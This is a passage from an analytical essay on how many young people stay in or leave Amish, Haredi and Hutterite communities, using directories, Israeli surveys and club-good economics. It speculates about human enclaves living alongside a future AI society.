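Ericksen and colleagues argued that parents keep their children by setting them up on farms. Three-quarters of the young Lancaster farm owners they interviewed had obtained their farms from relatives. Rising land prices had made this much harder. Of 36 men who married in 1962, 29 owned farms by 1976, but only 5 of the 35 who married in 1972 did. Among the siblings of the 1962 couples, 7 percent had left the Amish, compared with 17 percent of the siblings of the 1972 couples, who were presumably younger. Of the grown children of men who were farming, 98 percent were still Amish, compared with 87 percent of the children of men who were not. The second group was 5.7 times as likely to have left.

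This last comparison is weaker than it appears. Only 18 of the 58 fathers were still farming, and many of the rest were older men who had retired from it, so the researchers were largely comparing the children of younger farmers with the children of older ones. They found no relationship between a father's age and his children's leaving, but their own figures by year of birth show that older children were several times as likely to have left as the youngest.

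Greksa and Korbin used a slightly different measure, the share of families that had lost at least one child. In Geauga that was 15 percent of farming families and 23 percent of others. Farming families also did better in Lancaster, but in Geauga almost the whole gap came from families whose fathers' work fell into no standard category, such as day labourers, a butcher and a golf course employee. Of these families, 42 percent had lost a child, compared with 14 percent of the other non-farming families. Families whose fathers worked in factories, lumber yards or construction did slightly better than farmers, at 12 to 13 percent. Meyers likewise found only a small difference in Elkhart-LaGrange, which was not statistically significant.

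The dates may explain part of the disagreement, since the Lancaster interviews took place 17 years before the Geauga directory appeared. Greksa and Korbin also think farming matters more to the Lancaster Amish, many of whom take wage work only until they can buy a farm. In Geauga no occupation seems to rank above another as long as a man can provide for his family. Wage earners there appear to earn more than farmers, so they can do more to help their children start out.

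On this evidence, farming probably matters less than whether parents can settle their children in work that the community respects. Factory work could be grounds for excommunication earlier in the twentieth century, so the Amish had to change their rules before it could fill that role, and they needed factories that would hire them. If Lancaster in the 1970s is a guide, young people would be more likely to leave an enclave beside an AI society if it had neither enough land nor outside employers. The parallel is loose, because the Lancaster Amish who left could find work elsewhere, while people who left an enclave for an AI society might not need to work.

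### Strict and mild affiliations

Retention differs more between affiliations than between settlements. Hickey, citing a book by Charles Hurst and David McConnell, reports that in Ohio in 2005 the Andy Weaver Amish, a very conservative affiliation, kept 97 percent of their children, the Old Order 86 percent and the New Order 60 percent. The average was 83 percent.

*The Amish*, a 2013 book, reported a similar pattern. According to the Associated Press, fewer than 6 percent of children leave the more traditional groups, while about half leave the most progressive ones. The traditional groups also have nine or ten children per family, nearly twice as many as the progressive ones.

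Differences this large show in the age structure. In *Amish Population Pyramids*, Colyer, Stein and colleagues used the 2010 directory for Holmes County, Ohio, to chart each affiliation by age and sex. The charts for the Andy Weaver and Old Order churches had the broad base of a rapidly growing population, but the New Order's did not, which implies that its population was roughly constant. At 60 percent retention, a population stays constant with about 3.3 children per woman, so the New Order must have had either small families by Amish standards or heavier losses than the 2005 figure suggests.

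Hickey's explanation is that the more a group's life differs from its neighbours', the harder its young people find it to manage outside and the more threatening the outside looks to them. Children in the strictest groups also learn that they will go to hell if they do not join the church. He explains the long-term rise in retention the same way, since American life has moved away from Amish life much faster than the Amish have changed.

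Some evidence fits this account. In the Fisher history, defection was highest among people born before 1880, when the Amish presumably lived much as other farmers did. Limited schooling also makes it harder to prosper outside. Wang (2015) compared Amish people who grew up before and after the Amish won exemption from compulsory high school and estimated that the exemption cut their schooling by 10 to 13 months and their hourly wages by 20 to 34 percent.

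But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because American and Amish life were also moving apart in the 1960s and 1970s, when Lancaster was losing more of its young than before. Limits on schooling may also drive some people out. Ericksen and colleagues cite earlier research by Hostetler in which wanting more education was the second most common reason for leaving, after wanting a more intense religious life.

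Donald Kraybill, co-author of *The Amish*, gave the Associated Press another reason, which is that conservative groups tend to live in more secluded places, where the outside world seems distant and intimidating. Close ties with outsiders do seem to matter to those who leave. Faulkner's interviewees said that friendships with non-Amish co-workers had introduced them to other ways of thinking and helped them get by after leaving, while dealings with customers had mattered less. Yet she interviewed only leavers, and many who stay may have had such friends too. Seclusion may help a community keep its young, but defection fell in two settlements without much of it. In Geauga it fell while more men took jobs outside, and it also fell in Elkhart-LaGrange, where industry is the main occupation, according to Elizabethtown College's *The Amish and Their Neighbors* (2022).

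Kraybill's other suggestion better explains the low retention of the mild groups. The most progressive Amish live much like related churches that permit cars, so their children have only a short step to take. Hickey agrees that young people from milder affiliations may join a less strict church, sometimes with their family's tacit approval, while those who leave the strictest groups are more likely to join no church at all. An Old Order reader who replied to Faulkner described the same pattern in Holmes County, where people who left the Old Order usually joined Mennonite or similar churches, but few who left the Swartzentrubers did. Some Swartzentrubers had joined the reader's own Old Order church, and the Swartzentrubers shunned them for it. When a strict group punishes even a small step, its members can be left to choose between staying and breaking with the community entirely.

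A New Order child who joins a car-driving Mennonite church counts as lost to the Amish, but may still dress plainly and live a few miles away. The 60 percent retention figure therefore exaggerates how many young people leave for the surrounding society. Even people who leave for higher education are often fond of what they left. Peaceful Societies summarises a 2006 survey by Paul Nisley of formerly Amish professionals, many of whom treasured their background although they would not go back.

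Shunning and close ties within a congregation may also affect retention. Holmes writes that affiliations with harsher shunning lose fewer members, though if those affiliations are also stricter in other ways, the effect of shunning alone is hard to judge. Stein, Corcoran and colleagues (2020), in *Congregational Cohesion, Retention, and the Consequences of Size Reduction*, traced family ties within one Old Order congregation through successive directories. Retention was higher when the congregation was more closely knit, and larger congregations were less closely knit. Splitting a congregation did not restore its cohesion if the members who left had been central to the network.

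The strictest groups may also be the least well measured. Not every community publishes a directory, and the directories used in Anderson's recent work miss about a tenth of the Amish. If the missing communities are mostly strict, the true retention rate is higher than 85 percent, but only by one or two points even if those communities kept every child.

The comparison between affiliations suggests that how many of its young an enclave beside an AI society kept would depend a good deal on its neighbours. If a milder community nearby accepted AI doctors and tutors but kept the same faith and customs, many of the enclave's young might move there, as New Order children move to Mennonite churches. They would leave the enclave without joining the AI society. If the AI society were the only alternative, fewer might leave, but those who did would probably join it fully.

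## Leaving Haredi society and Hutterite colonies

Most people who leave Haredi society in Israel join a less strict religious group rather than becoming secular, much as New Order Amish children join Mennonite churches that allow cars. The Haredim are therefore a large-scale example of a strict community with less strict religious groups around it, and government surveys and school records cover them much better than church directories cover the Amish. Researchers know far less about the Hutterites.

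### Who was raised Haredi, and who has left

Haredi society has no baptism to mark membership. Regev and Gordon (2021), in *Trends in Joining and Leaving the Ultra-Orthodox Sector*, a report for the Israel Democracy Institute, therefore used schooling to determine who was raised Haredi and adults' descriptions of themselves to determine who is Haredi now.

Official school categories were not accurate enough for this. About 5 percent of the schools that the state supervises as Haredi serve other religious families, and most girls' schools of Chabad, a Hasidic movement, are not registered as Haredi. Regev and Gordon started with a list of high schools that were certainly Haredi, mostly because they were registered as such and entered no pupils for matriculation exams. They added a doubtful school to the list if more than 75 percent of its pupils' siblings had gone to schools already on it,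 and repeated this until they had classified every school.

They then counted people as raised Haredi if most of the children in their family had gone to Haredi schools. This included people who had switched to another kind of school while their siblings stayed. They matched about 10,000 of these people to the labour force surveys of Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, which record how religious respondents say they are. Of those aged 20 to 64 in 2017, 13.3 percent no longer called themselves Haredi.

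A second estimate, made as a check, uses where people sent their children to school instead of what they called themselves. Among people aged 35 to 49 who had gone to a Haredi high school, 14.3 percent did not send their own children to one. The two estimates agree, which is reassuring, though both depend on the same list of schools.

Haredi society has several streams. Hasidim follow dynasties of rabbis, while the Lithuanian stream centres on yeshivas, academies for the study of religious texts. Sephardi Haredim have their roots in the Jewish communities of the Middle East and North Africa. Defection differed greatly between them:

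| Stream | Share who had left |
|---|---|
| Hasidic, apart from Chabad | 5.4% |
| Lithuanian | 8.6% |
| Chabad | 16.9% |
| Sephardi, educated in Lithuanian schools | 17.0% |
| Sephardi | 26.4% |
| All Haredim | 13.3% |

Sephardim made up about a third of Haredim but 57 percent of those who had left. Sephardi Haredim still kept 74 percent of their children, well above the break-even rate of about 31 percent for Haredim as a whole.

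Men left only slightly more often than women, 13.8 percent compared with 12.8 percent. This surprised Regev and Gordon, because most observers had assumed a large gap. Among people aged 19 to 25, the gap was about four percentage points. Regev and Gordon suggest that women leave later, or more quietly, because the community treats them more harshly when they go.

### The children of people who joined

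Many Sephardi Haredim joined the community recently. In the 1980s and 1990s, thousands of less observant Sephardi families became Haredi as Shas, a Sephardi Haredi party, gained influence and set up its own school network. About 15 percent of Haredi adults grew up outside the community, and 58 percent of them are of Sephardi origin.

Regev and Gordon compared people aged 19 to 25 who had all gone to Haredi high schools. Among those whose parents had also gone to one, 5.5 percent no longer called themselves Haredi. The figure was 30.7 percent among those whose parents had not, which usually means that the parents became Haredi later. A third of that 30.7 percent called themselves "very religious", and some of them may still live among Haredim. The 5.5 percent understates how many people leave established families, because it omits those who left before high school or will leave after 25.

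Recent arrival cannot fully explain Sephardi losses. An English abstract of the Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* puts the leaving rate among long-established Sephardi families at about 20 percent, still far above the Hasidic and Lithuanian rates.

Evidence from tens of thousands of Haredi joiners, like that from the 154 Amish converts, suggests that a new enclave would find its founders' children the hardest to keep. If an enclave lost 31 percent of its first generation, it would keep 69 percent, barely above the break-even rate of 67 percent at three children per woman. This estimate extrapolates from one country and may be too hopeful, since the children of Haredi joiners grew up with a large established community around them.

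### Why the estimates differ

Out for Change, an Israeli organisation that helps people who leave Haredi society, published a study of them in February 2025. Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* (The Times of Israel) that the study drew mainly on the Central Bureau of Statistics' Social Survey. From 2007 to 2012 and again from 2017, that survey included questions on how religious respondents were and how religious their household had been when they were 15. The researchers also used a labour force survey that recorded which yeshivas men had attended, and questioned 1,206 self-identified former Haredim.

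In both studies defection fell and then rose again. The groups of birth years don't match exactly, so the table pairs the nearest ones.

| Born (Out for Change) | Had left | Born (Regev and Gordon) | Had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | about 13% | 1953–1962 | about 18% |
| Later 1960s and 1970s | about 7.5% | 1970s | lowest rates |
| 1982–1986 | 8.9% | 1983–1987 | 10.3% |
| 1987–1991 | 10.3% | 1988–1992 | 12.0% |
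| 1992–1996 | 11.3% | 1993–1997 | 12.8% |
| 1997–2001 | 12.5% | – | – |

Regev and Gordon's rates are higher than Out for Change's by about 1.5 percentage points among people born since the early 1980s, and by about five points among the oldest. This is most likely because the studies defined a Haredi upbringing differently. Some parents send their children to Haredi schools without calling themselves Haredi. Regev and Gordon would count those children as raised Haredi, and as leavers if they called themselves merely religious as adults. Out for Change would not count them, because they would describe their childhood home as religious. Regev and Gordon acknowledge the problem, which they think is most common in one of the Sephardi school networks. About a fifth of their leavers called themselves very religious. If none of these had really left, the overall rate would fall from 13.3 to about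 10.6 percent.

Both studies probably also miss some losses. Yehuda Moses, whom Tercatin interviewed, grew up in the Belz Hasidic community and began to leave at 25, after its grand rabbi excommunicated him for criticising a fundraising drive for a new synagogue. He was married with five children, who all left with him. Children who leave that young may have lived in a non-Haredi home at 15 and gone to a non-Haredi high school, and neither method would then count them as losses.

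The Pew Research Center's *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel* reports that fewer than 1 percent of Israeli Jews in a 2024 survey had been raised Haredi and had switched to another group. That is a share of all Israeli Jews, not of those raised Haredi, so it conflicts less with the two studies than it seems to. By Regev and Gordon's count, leavers are about 1.6 percent of non-Haredi Jews aged 20 to 64, or roughly 1.4 percent of all Jews of that age. At that rate, Pew's sample of 591 Jewish adults should have included eight or nine leavers. Fewer than 1 percent means at most five, a shortfall that chance could easily produce. Pew did not calculate a Haredi retention rate because it had interviewed too few people raised Haredi.

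Its survey is more useful for comparing the Haredim with their neighbours. Only about six in ten Israeli Jews raised Dati (religious but not Haredi) still identified that way, and the share was similar for those raised Masorti (traditional). Both groups live much closer to secular society than Haredim do. The New Order Amish in Ohio also kept about six in ten of their children. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but in both countries the less strict religious groups lost far more of their children than the stricter ones.

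In a study for the Taub Center, a research institute in Jerusalem, Alex Weinreb and Nachum Blass counted departures without a survey, by tracking movements between school systems from 2001 to 2015. They found the Haredi system 7.7 percent smaller than they had expected. Regev and Gordon object that many religious families use Haredi primary schools because of cost or belief and then choose other high schools, so changing school systems doesn't necessarily mean a family has changed its way of life.

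### Closure, subsidies and the turn in the trend

As in Lancaster and Geauga, a higher rate among the oldest people may partly reflect the extra years they have had to leave. But the younger groups have left more often despite having had less time, so defection has almost certainly increased since the cohorts of the 1970s. Adar Anisman, head of research at Out for Change, says that most leavers go by the age of 25, so the rate for the youngest group may still rise a little.

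Anisman attributes the earlier fall in leaving to growing insularity. She says Haredi society was more open in the first decades of the state, when many people left, and became more insular from the 1970s, which made leaving harder. Regev and Gordon suggest the same. The timing fits reasonably well, since people born around 1960 were reaching adulthood as the community began to close, and those born later left much less often. But neither study tested the idea against a measure of insularity, such as how many Haredim worked or studied alongside outsiders, so the evidence for it is limited to the timing.

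Money could explain part of the same fall in defection. People born in the 1970s were the least likely to leave and the most likely to join. They were in their twenties in the 1990s, when state allowances for large families were generous and Shas was growing stronger. However, Out for Change found that defection was already low among people born in the 1960s, most of whom would have decided whether to stay before the 1990s, so closure explains their low rate better than allowances do.

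In 2003 the Israeli government cut the allowances sharply, and Regev and Gordon think this helped push defection back up. Young Haredi families fell into financial difficulty, donations shrank, and parents had less to pass on. More Haredim took jobs and studied for degrees, which brought them into closer contact with other Israelis. Economists have a theory of how subsidies affect strict communities, but Regev and Gordon's evidence for this effect is again mostly timing. Between the cohorts of the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, defection rose among Sephardim and Hasidim but stayed level in the Lithuanian stream. The cuts affected Lithuanian families too, so the cuts alone cannot explain the rise in the other two groups.

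The children of joiners may explain some of the rise in defection, because those whose parents joined in the 1990s were reaching adulthood when it happened. They were at least 28 percent of leavers aged 19 to 25. If the same share held among people born from 1993 to 1997, 12.8 percent of whom left, children of joiners would account for about 3.6 percentage points of that rate, more than the whole increase of 2.5 points since the cohort of 1983 to 1987. Earlier cohorts also included some children of joiners, so this is only an upper limit on how much of the increase they could explain. Regev and Gordon suspect that many of these families were Haredi "for one generation". If so, the allowances of the 1990s may have raised defection twenty years later by attracting families whose children did not stay.

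Contact with the outside world is no better established as a cause of leaving. According to Cahaner and Malach's statistical report, Haredi integration slowed in the decade to 2025, with the number of yeshiva students growing faster than the population and participation in higher education growing no faster. Yet people born from 1997 to 2001, who came of age in that decade, have left at the highest rate since the cohort born around 1960. Earlier contact could still have had a delayed effect, but nobody has shown that it did.

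Many Haredi leaders argue that army service makes young men secular. Out for Change used surveys of 663 men who had served to examine whether they began to leave the community before or after enlisting, The Jerusalem Post reports. In ordinary units, 87 percent had enlisted during or after their departure, compared with 71 percent in units set up for Haredim. The other 29 percent in the Haredi units either stayed Haredi or began to leave after enlisting. Service may therefore draw some men out, but most had already begun to leave when they enlisted. Out for Change has an interest in the result because it campaigns for better support for leavers in the army.

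### What defection does to the forecasts

Among people aged 20 to 64 in 2017, more had joined Haredi society than had left it, about 59,500 against 53,400. The balance has reversed among the young. Of those born from 1993 to 1997, about 12,200 had left and 4,900 had joined. Regev and Gordon describe leaving as ten times as common as joining in this group because they compare rates. Almost 13 percent of those raised Haredi had left, while little more than 1 percent of other Jews had joined. The numbers of people leaving and joining differ less than the rates because there are many more non-Haredi Jews.

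Regev and Gordon then recalculated the official population forecast, which had ignored people leaving and joining Haredi society. They assumed that 4.5 percent of each generation of Haredim would leave between the ages of 15 and 19, 8 percent of the rest between 20 and 24, and 2 percent of those remaining between 25 and 29, for a total loss of about 14 percent. They also assumed that 1.8 percent of other Jews would join by the age of 34, and kept the official rates of natural growth.

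On these assumptions, the Haredi population would be about 5.86 million in 2067, compared with 6.78 million in the official forecast, a difference of about 925,000 people, or 14 percent. Some 420,000 people would leave over the fifty years and 176,000 would join. The shortfall exceeds the number of leavers because the community would also lose the large families they would have had. Even the lower figure is more than five times the 2017 Haredi population of about 1.03 million.

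Falling birth rates may matter more than defection. Israel National News reports a later study by the Institute for Haredi Strategy and Policy, which found that Haredim are also marrying later, with 36 percent of those aged 18 to 24 married, down from 46 percent in 2014. The institute now expects Haredim to be 22 percent of Israel's population in 2065, more than a quarter below earlier estimates of about 30 percent. The two revisions are only roughly comparable, because one is to a number of people and the other to a share of the country's population.

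### Life after leaving

In the Out for Change study, 46 percent of former Haredim called themselves religious, 20 percent traditional-religious, 16 percent traditional but not very religious, and 18 percent secular. Regev and Gordon, using different categories, similarly found that 64 percent of leavers were religious or very religious. Anisman concludes that people leave mostly to find a different way of life and less because they lose faith. Leavers' present beliefs support that conclusion but cannot prove it, since someone may leave over doubts and later settle into a milder observance. Moses took more than two decades to become completely secular.

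Leaving also tends to hurt people financially. Former Haredi men often lack English and mathematics, because Haredi boys' schools teach little of either. Tercatin reports that 58 percent of them worked in low-skilled jobs, compared with 33 percent of men who were still Haredi and 35 percent of non-Haredi men. Only 54 percent of former Haredim were satisfied with their finances, compared with 73 percent of current Haredim and 65 percent of other Jews. Leavers in their twenties were 12 percentage points less likely than non-Haredi Jews of the same age to cover their monthly expenses. Older leavers did about as well as others their age, perhaps because people catch up in time or because those who left in earlier decades were better prepared.

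Researchers disagree about how leaving affects family ties. In the Out for Change survey, only 10 percent of former Haredim had lost all contact with their parents. Thirty-six percent of those who had left in the past two years described a close connection, as did 40 percent of those who had left about a decade earlier. *Migration Without a Passport* (Inbar, Levy-Zohar and Loef, 2025), a study for the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute in Jerusalem, draws on earlier research and on interviews with former Haredim and the professionals who work with them. It reports that most leavers went through a period of estrangement, temporary or lasting, and that many suffered distress and loneliness. Both findings could be true if most families reconcile, because a one-time survey would miss estrangement that had already ended. But Inbar and colleagues write only that reconciliation sometimes follows, and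 Out for Change questioned different people at each stage, so it cannot show how many families reconciled.

Estimates of distress among former Haredim depend on who runs the survey. In the official survey, 25 percent reported loneliness and 29 percent depression, about the same as non-Haredi Jews. In Out for Change's own survey, 75 percent reported loneliness and 66 percent depression, though the organisation acknowledges that its respondents may not be typical. Leah Bloy, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University who took no part in the study, suggests that people from Haredi backgrounds are less willing to tell government interviewers about their troubles.

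### Leaving a colony

Young Hutterites, like young Amish people, can leave before or after baptism. Hostetler's encyclopedia entry *Hutterites* puts baptism at about 19 for women and between 20 and 26 for men. Hutterites regard it as the start of adulthood, and young people must join the church this way before they can marry within the colonies. After marriage, a woman usually moves to her husband's colony. Someone who leaves gives up home, work and daily companions all at once, and takes no share of the colony's property.

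Hostetler writes that Hutterites cannot forgive two offences, shedding another person's blood and deserting the colony. But some people who leave do return, according to Carol Maendel, a Hutterite from North Dakota. In *The Nine* (2013), her reply to a book by nine people who had left their colonies, she agrees that many people leave, for all sorts of reasons, and complains that the nine never mention those who come back. She gives no numbers and does not say whether those who returned had been baptised. If some had, either Hostetler overstated the rule or the colonies have relaxed it.

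Three of the nine came from Maendel's own colony. By her account, an outside preacher visited a few times and won over a handful of its young people, and the nine now attend a small church he leads. A religious alternative seems to have drawn them away as a group. Maendel is a party to the dispute, and nine people are a very small sample, but her account fits Hostetler's earlier finding that Amish people most often left because they wanted a more intense religious life.

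Maendel offers herself as a counterexample to the idea that sheltering keeps people in. She went to a public school in town, got a driver's licence at 15 and, she believes, knew the outside world better before her baptism than any of the nine did. Some colonies are very sheltered, while others allow women to drive or young people to play sports. Nobody appears to have compared how many of their young the two kinds keep.

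### How many Hutterites leave

The usual estimate of Hutterite attrition, less than 2 percent, comes from Hostetler. Steven Nolt told Anabaptist World that Hostetler had documented 98 percent retention into the 1970s. If that is correct, the Hutterites kept more of their children than any Amish affiliation whose rate is given above. The encyclopedia entry gives the same low attrition alongside a 1990 population figure, but it also gives nine children per family, and by 1990 Hutterite women were having 4.8. Since the family size is older than the population count, the attrition rate is probably out of date too.

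More recent estimates are vague. Rod Janzen and Max Stanton, in a 2010 book on the Hutterites, list higher defection among the reasons for the drop in births, along with later marriage and a preference for smaller families. Nolt thinks retention is lower than it was in the 1970s but doubts that it is still falling. He describes it as similar to retention in other Plain (traditional Anabaptist) groups, and he puts Amish retention at 85 to 90 percent. This would mean that 10 to 15 percent of Hutterite children leave, though the estimate rests on Nolt's impression rather than a count.

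Population growth gives a rough check on whether Hutterite retention has fallen. Hostetler gives a growth rate of 4 percent a year for the period of large families. From 1990 to 2024, the population rose from 31,521 to 58,392, an average of 1.8 percent a year. With a 30-year generation, a fall from nine children to 4.8 would lower growth by log(9 / 4.8) / 30, or about 2.1 percentage points a year. That would explain almost all of the slowdown, so a large fall in retention is unlikely.

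The check has two weaknesses that work in opposite directions. A population with many children keeps growing for decades after births fall, as those children have families of their own, and this could hide substantial defection. If births fell further after 1990, smaller families would explain even more of the slowdown. Nolt suggests that Hutterite families might stay small because colonies build their housing to a fairly standard plan, so a couple cannot simply add a room as an Amish family can.

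The newest count leaves the Hutterite growth rate uncertain. Janzen and Stanton found 483 colonies in 2009, and the 2024 directory lists 544, an increase of 12.6 percent. Nobody counted people in 2009, but typical colony sizes imply a population between 47,092 and 55,352, so growth since then could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 percent a year. The Canadian Encyclopedia gives the 2016 census figure for Canada as 35,010 people in 370 colonies, while the 2024 directory lists 41,821 people there, which would mean growth of 2.2 percent a year. The higher rate probably comes from different counting methods rather than a sudden surge in Canada.

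The Lehrerleut increased their number of colonies by 16.5 percent between 2009 and 2024, while the Schmiedeleut, the largest of the three main Hutterite branches, added about 9 percent. The Young Center's researchers suspect that frustration over a 1992 split in the Schmiedeleut may have slowed their growth. They did not establish whether people left, had fewer children or put off founding new colonies. Hutterites are forming another 39 colonies, nearly all in Alberta and Saskatchewan.

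The 2024 Hutterite directory is the first to give the numbers of adults and children in each colony. Unlike the Amish directories, it does not record where those children go as adults, so a colony that loses a tenth of its young people to the outside can look the same as one with slightly smaller families.

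## What keeps the young in, and whether they choose freely

Young people stay in these communities both for what they gain by staying and for what they would lose by leaving. Staying gives them relatives nearby, help in hard times, a spouse who shares their way of life, a settled role, and a faith that gives meaning to the rest. Leaving can mean losing family ties, work, property or standing. The two overlap, because someone who leaves also gives up the benefits of staying. Some losses would remain however kindly a community treated its leavers, while others come from its own rules. A woman who left with a diploma, some savings and her parents' blessing would still miss her family's daily company, but she would not be poor or shunned.

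A high retention rate alone does not show whether young people stay because they like the life or because leaving is too hard.

### What leaving costs

Mutual aid is a club good, a benefit that a group produces jointly and only its members enjoy. Among the Amish it replaces much of the welfare state. According to the record in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Amish schooling, the Amish of Green County, Wisconsin, had no unemployment and no known recipients of public assistance. Congress had exempted groups like theirs from Social Security taxes if they looked after their own dependants and gave up the benefits. A member who left in middle age would therefore probably have little claim to a state pension.

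Amish schooling also prepares the young for Amish life but can put them at a disadvantage if they leave. The parents in the case accepted eight grades because their children had to read the Bible, farm and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it would have taken teenagers away from home just when they were learning Amish work and attitudes. Donald Erickson, an education scholar who testified for them, thought learning by doing was ideal preparation for Amish life. Those who stay reach adulthood with a trade and a place in the community, while those who leave have no high school diploma and may earn less as a result. Wang estimates that the exemption from high school cut wages by at least a fifth.

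Hutterites who leave also lose any share in the colony's property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsion of several members of a Manitoba colony who had joined the Radio Church of God, and ruled that they had no claim to a proportional share of the colony's assets. The law professor Alvin Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that a colony holds its land and businesses in trust for all its members and that no individual owns any part. Even someone who has worked there for a lifetime leaves with only their skills and whatever the colony chooses to give them.

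In 1992 the same court cancelled the expulsion of several members of the Lakeside colony because the colony had not given them proper notice. The colony gave notice and expelled them again, and a Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion and awarded them nothing. But when the Schmiedeleut branch split and rival groups fought in court over several colonies, their leaders eventually agreed to divide those colonies' assets in proportion to each group's numbers. So a large group may be able to negotiate a share, though a Hutterite who leaves alone gets nothing. Both factions remained Hutterite, and colonies might be less generous to a group that gave up the faith. Still, property rules probably do more to stop the young leaving one by one than to stop many leaving together.

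Hutterites also practise shunning. In its Lakeside judgment, the Supreme Court of Canada described punishments ranging from eating and worshipping alone to complete avoidance by the community. The aim is reconciliation. Hutterites regard a person who refuses the punishment as having left the church voluntarily.

Money cannot replace everything that leavers lose. Ben-Gurion University's *Leaving A Demanding Religion Can Mirror the Psychological Challenges of Migration* describes a 2025 study by Yossi David and Yehudis Keller, who surveyed 781 former Haredim in Israel, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. They compare leaving to migration because people have to learn unfamiliar social norms and build a new community. Losing their old networks and sense of purpose left many vulnerable to depression and anxiety. Adjusting got little easier with years away, and leaving with a partner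 or close companion only slightly reduced depression. The survey covered only people who had left. The official Israeli survey found former Haredim no lonelier than other Jews, so the average leaver may do better than these results suggest. But if David and Keller are right that time helps little, the loss of community is the most lasting harm of leaving, and it occurs even when nobody punishes the leaver.

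### How strict rules can make a community worth staying in

Economists have argued that rules on dress and pleasure, though they may seem only a burden to the people who keep them, protect club goods (benefits shared among members) from free riders, who enjoy them without contributing. Carvalho (2018), in *Religious Clubs*, gives the example of San Francisco's Summer of Love in 1967, when students gave away food, clothing and medical care. The next year people came who wanted only the free goods, and the movement collapsed.

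Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that a group can benefit from making membership demanding. Odd dress and bans on outside pleasures drive away half-committed members, and those who remain gain from belonging to a more committed group.

In an invented example, a community has ten members, each with ten free hours a week. An hour of community work produces 4 units of benefit, which all members share equally, while an hour of outside pleasure is worth 1 unit to the person who enjoys it. Six committed members give all their hours to the community, and the other four give none. The six produce 6 × 10 × 4 = 240 units, so every member receives 24. The four also get 10 units from their own free time, which gives them 34, more than the members who do the work. If life outside is worth 30 units to the four, they will stay.

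The community now bans outside pleasures and requires odd dress, which takes 5 units from every member through embarrassment and lost friendships. A half-committed member who still did no work would get 24 − 5 = 19 units, much less than the 30 available outside, so the four half-committed members leave. The six who remain divide the 240 units and get 40 − 5 = 35 each, up from 24, even though the rules themselves produced nothing.

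The four might take up community work instead, since they no longer have a better use for their free hours. If all ten work, they produce 400 units and each member again gets 35. Carvalho calls the first effect screening and the second substitution.

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2010), in *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs*, tested the theory in a laboratory, among people with no shared faith or history. Participants divided money between themselves and a common fund, and could join groups that reduced the value of whatever they kept. In the researchers' own account (Oxford University Press, 2013), members of high-sacrifice groups got 55 cents for each dollar they kept. Participants chose to join such groups and were better off for it. Carvalho reports that screening contributed more to this gain than substitution did.

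The theory works best for adults who choose whether to join, as the participants did. Most Amish, Hutterites and Haredim were born into their communities. If strictness worked only by driving out the half-committed, strict groups should lose more of their young, yet the strictest Amish affiliations keep the most. This may be because a strict upbringing produces committed adults. Carvalho describes a model by the economist Mike McBride in which groups let newcomers take part for a while without contributing, so that they learn to value the life. Childhood may teach people born into a group to value it in the same way.

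The other possible reason is that members have poor prospects outside. Suppose that life outside were worth only 15 units to the four half-committed members, because they had little schooling and no contacts there. None of them would leave, even with the strict rules, and they would do the community's work because they had no better option. The community would look just as united as one whose members all wanted to be there.

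Carvalho and Mark Koyama modelled groups whose members can give either time or money. Strict rules help a group when wages are low, because they bring in more of members' time, but when wages are high the group does better to relax its rules and collect donations. They use the model to explain why Jewish emancipation in the nineteenth century, which gave Jews access to the wider economy, led to the liberal Reform movement in Germany but to ultra-Orthodoxy in eastern Europe. If an AI society had little use for human labour, people in an enclave would have time to give but earn little, which on this theory favours strictness. This is speculative, partly because people in an AI society might have large incomes without working.

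### Yeshivas and subsidies

Eli Berman applied the theory to Israel in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000). About 60 percent of prime-aged Haredi men were studying in yeshivas instead of working, although many of their families were poor. Students could defer military service, but they typically kept studying long after they became exempt. Berman argued that men studied for years to show their commitment to a community that supports its members generously, and that someone who wanted only the support would be unwilling to study for that long.

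In Berman's model, subsidies for members make membership more attractive to the half-committed, so the community demands more years of study to keep them out, and this extra sacrifice offsets much of the subsidy's benefit. The model offers an explanation for part of what Regev and Gordon described. More Haredim took jobs after Israel cut its allowances in 2003, as the model predicts, but the cuts would also have pushed poor families into work even if the community's expectations had not changed.

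Berman argued that policies which treat members and potential members alike would leave people better off. If an AI society subsidised an enclave, as Toffler wanted for his enclaves of the past, the subsidy might therefore make the community stricter as well as better funded. Paying people inside and outside equally would avoid this, because nobody would have to join or stay to receive the money. This extends Berman's argument to a case he did not consider.

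### What communes add

Communes offer a test outside the laboratory, because they depend on their members' cooperation to survive and many fail. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to find out whether the more demanding communes lasted longer. According to Carvalho's summary, religious communes were stricter than secular ones and lasted far longer. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Jonathan Haidt reports figures from Richard Sosis's work on a larger set of 200 communes, in which 39 percent of the religious communes were still going twenty years after their founding, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifice lasted longer, but among secular communes the amount of sacrifice made no difference.

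If this pattern holds today, founders with a secular objection to AI could not make their enclave last just by copying the Amish rulebook. Strict rules may depend on members believing they are sacred.

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, question whether religion itself helps communes survive. They argue that earlier researchers typically compared religious and secular communes without allowing for other differences between them. Among 454 modern American communes, religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they controlled for such differences. The factors that mattered were a commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land.

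The two findings may be compatible. If religion helps a commune to grow and to last, controlling for size and age removes part of religion's effect. The studies also cover communes from different centuries. Neither study counted how many children stayed, and a commune can survive for years by recruiting new members, so the evidence on retention is indirect. The most practical lesson from this evidence is that an enclave should own its land.

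### Does staying show consent?

In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that a community may run its affairs as it likes, however illiberally, provided its members are free to leave. In his view, members who would lose a great deal by leaving are still free, because they can choose to go even if the choice is hard. But he thinks this freedom is substantial only if there is a wider society open to people who leave.

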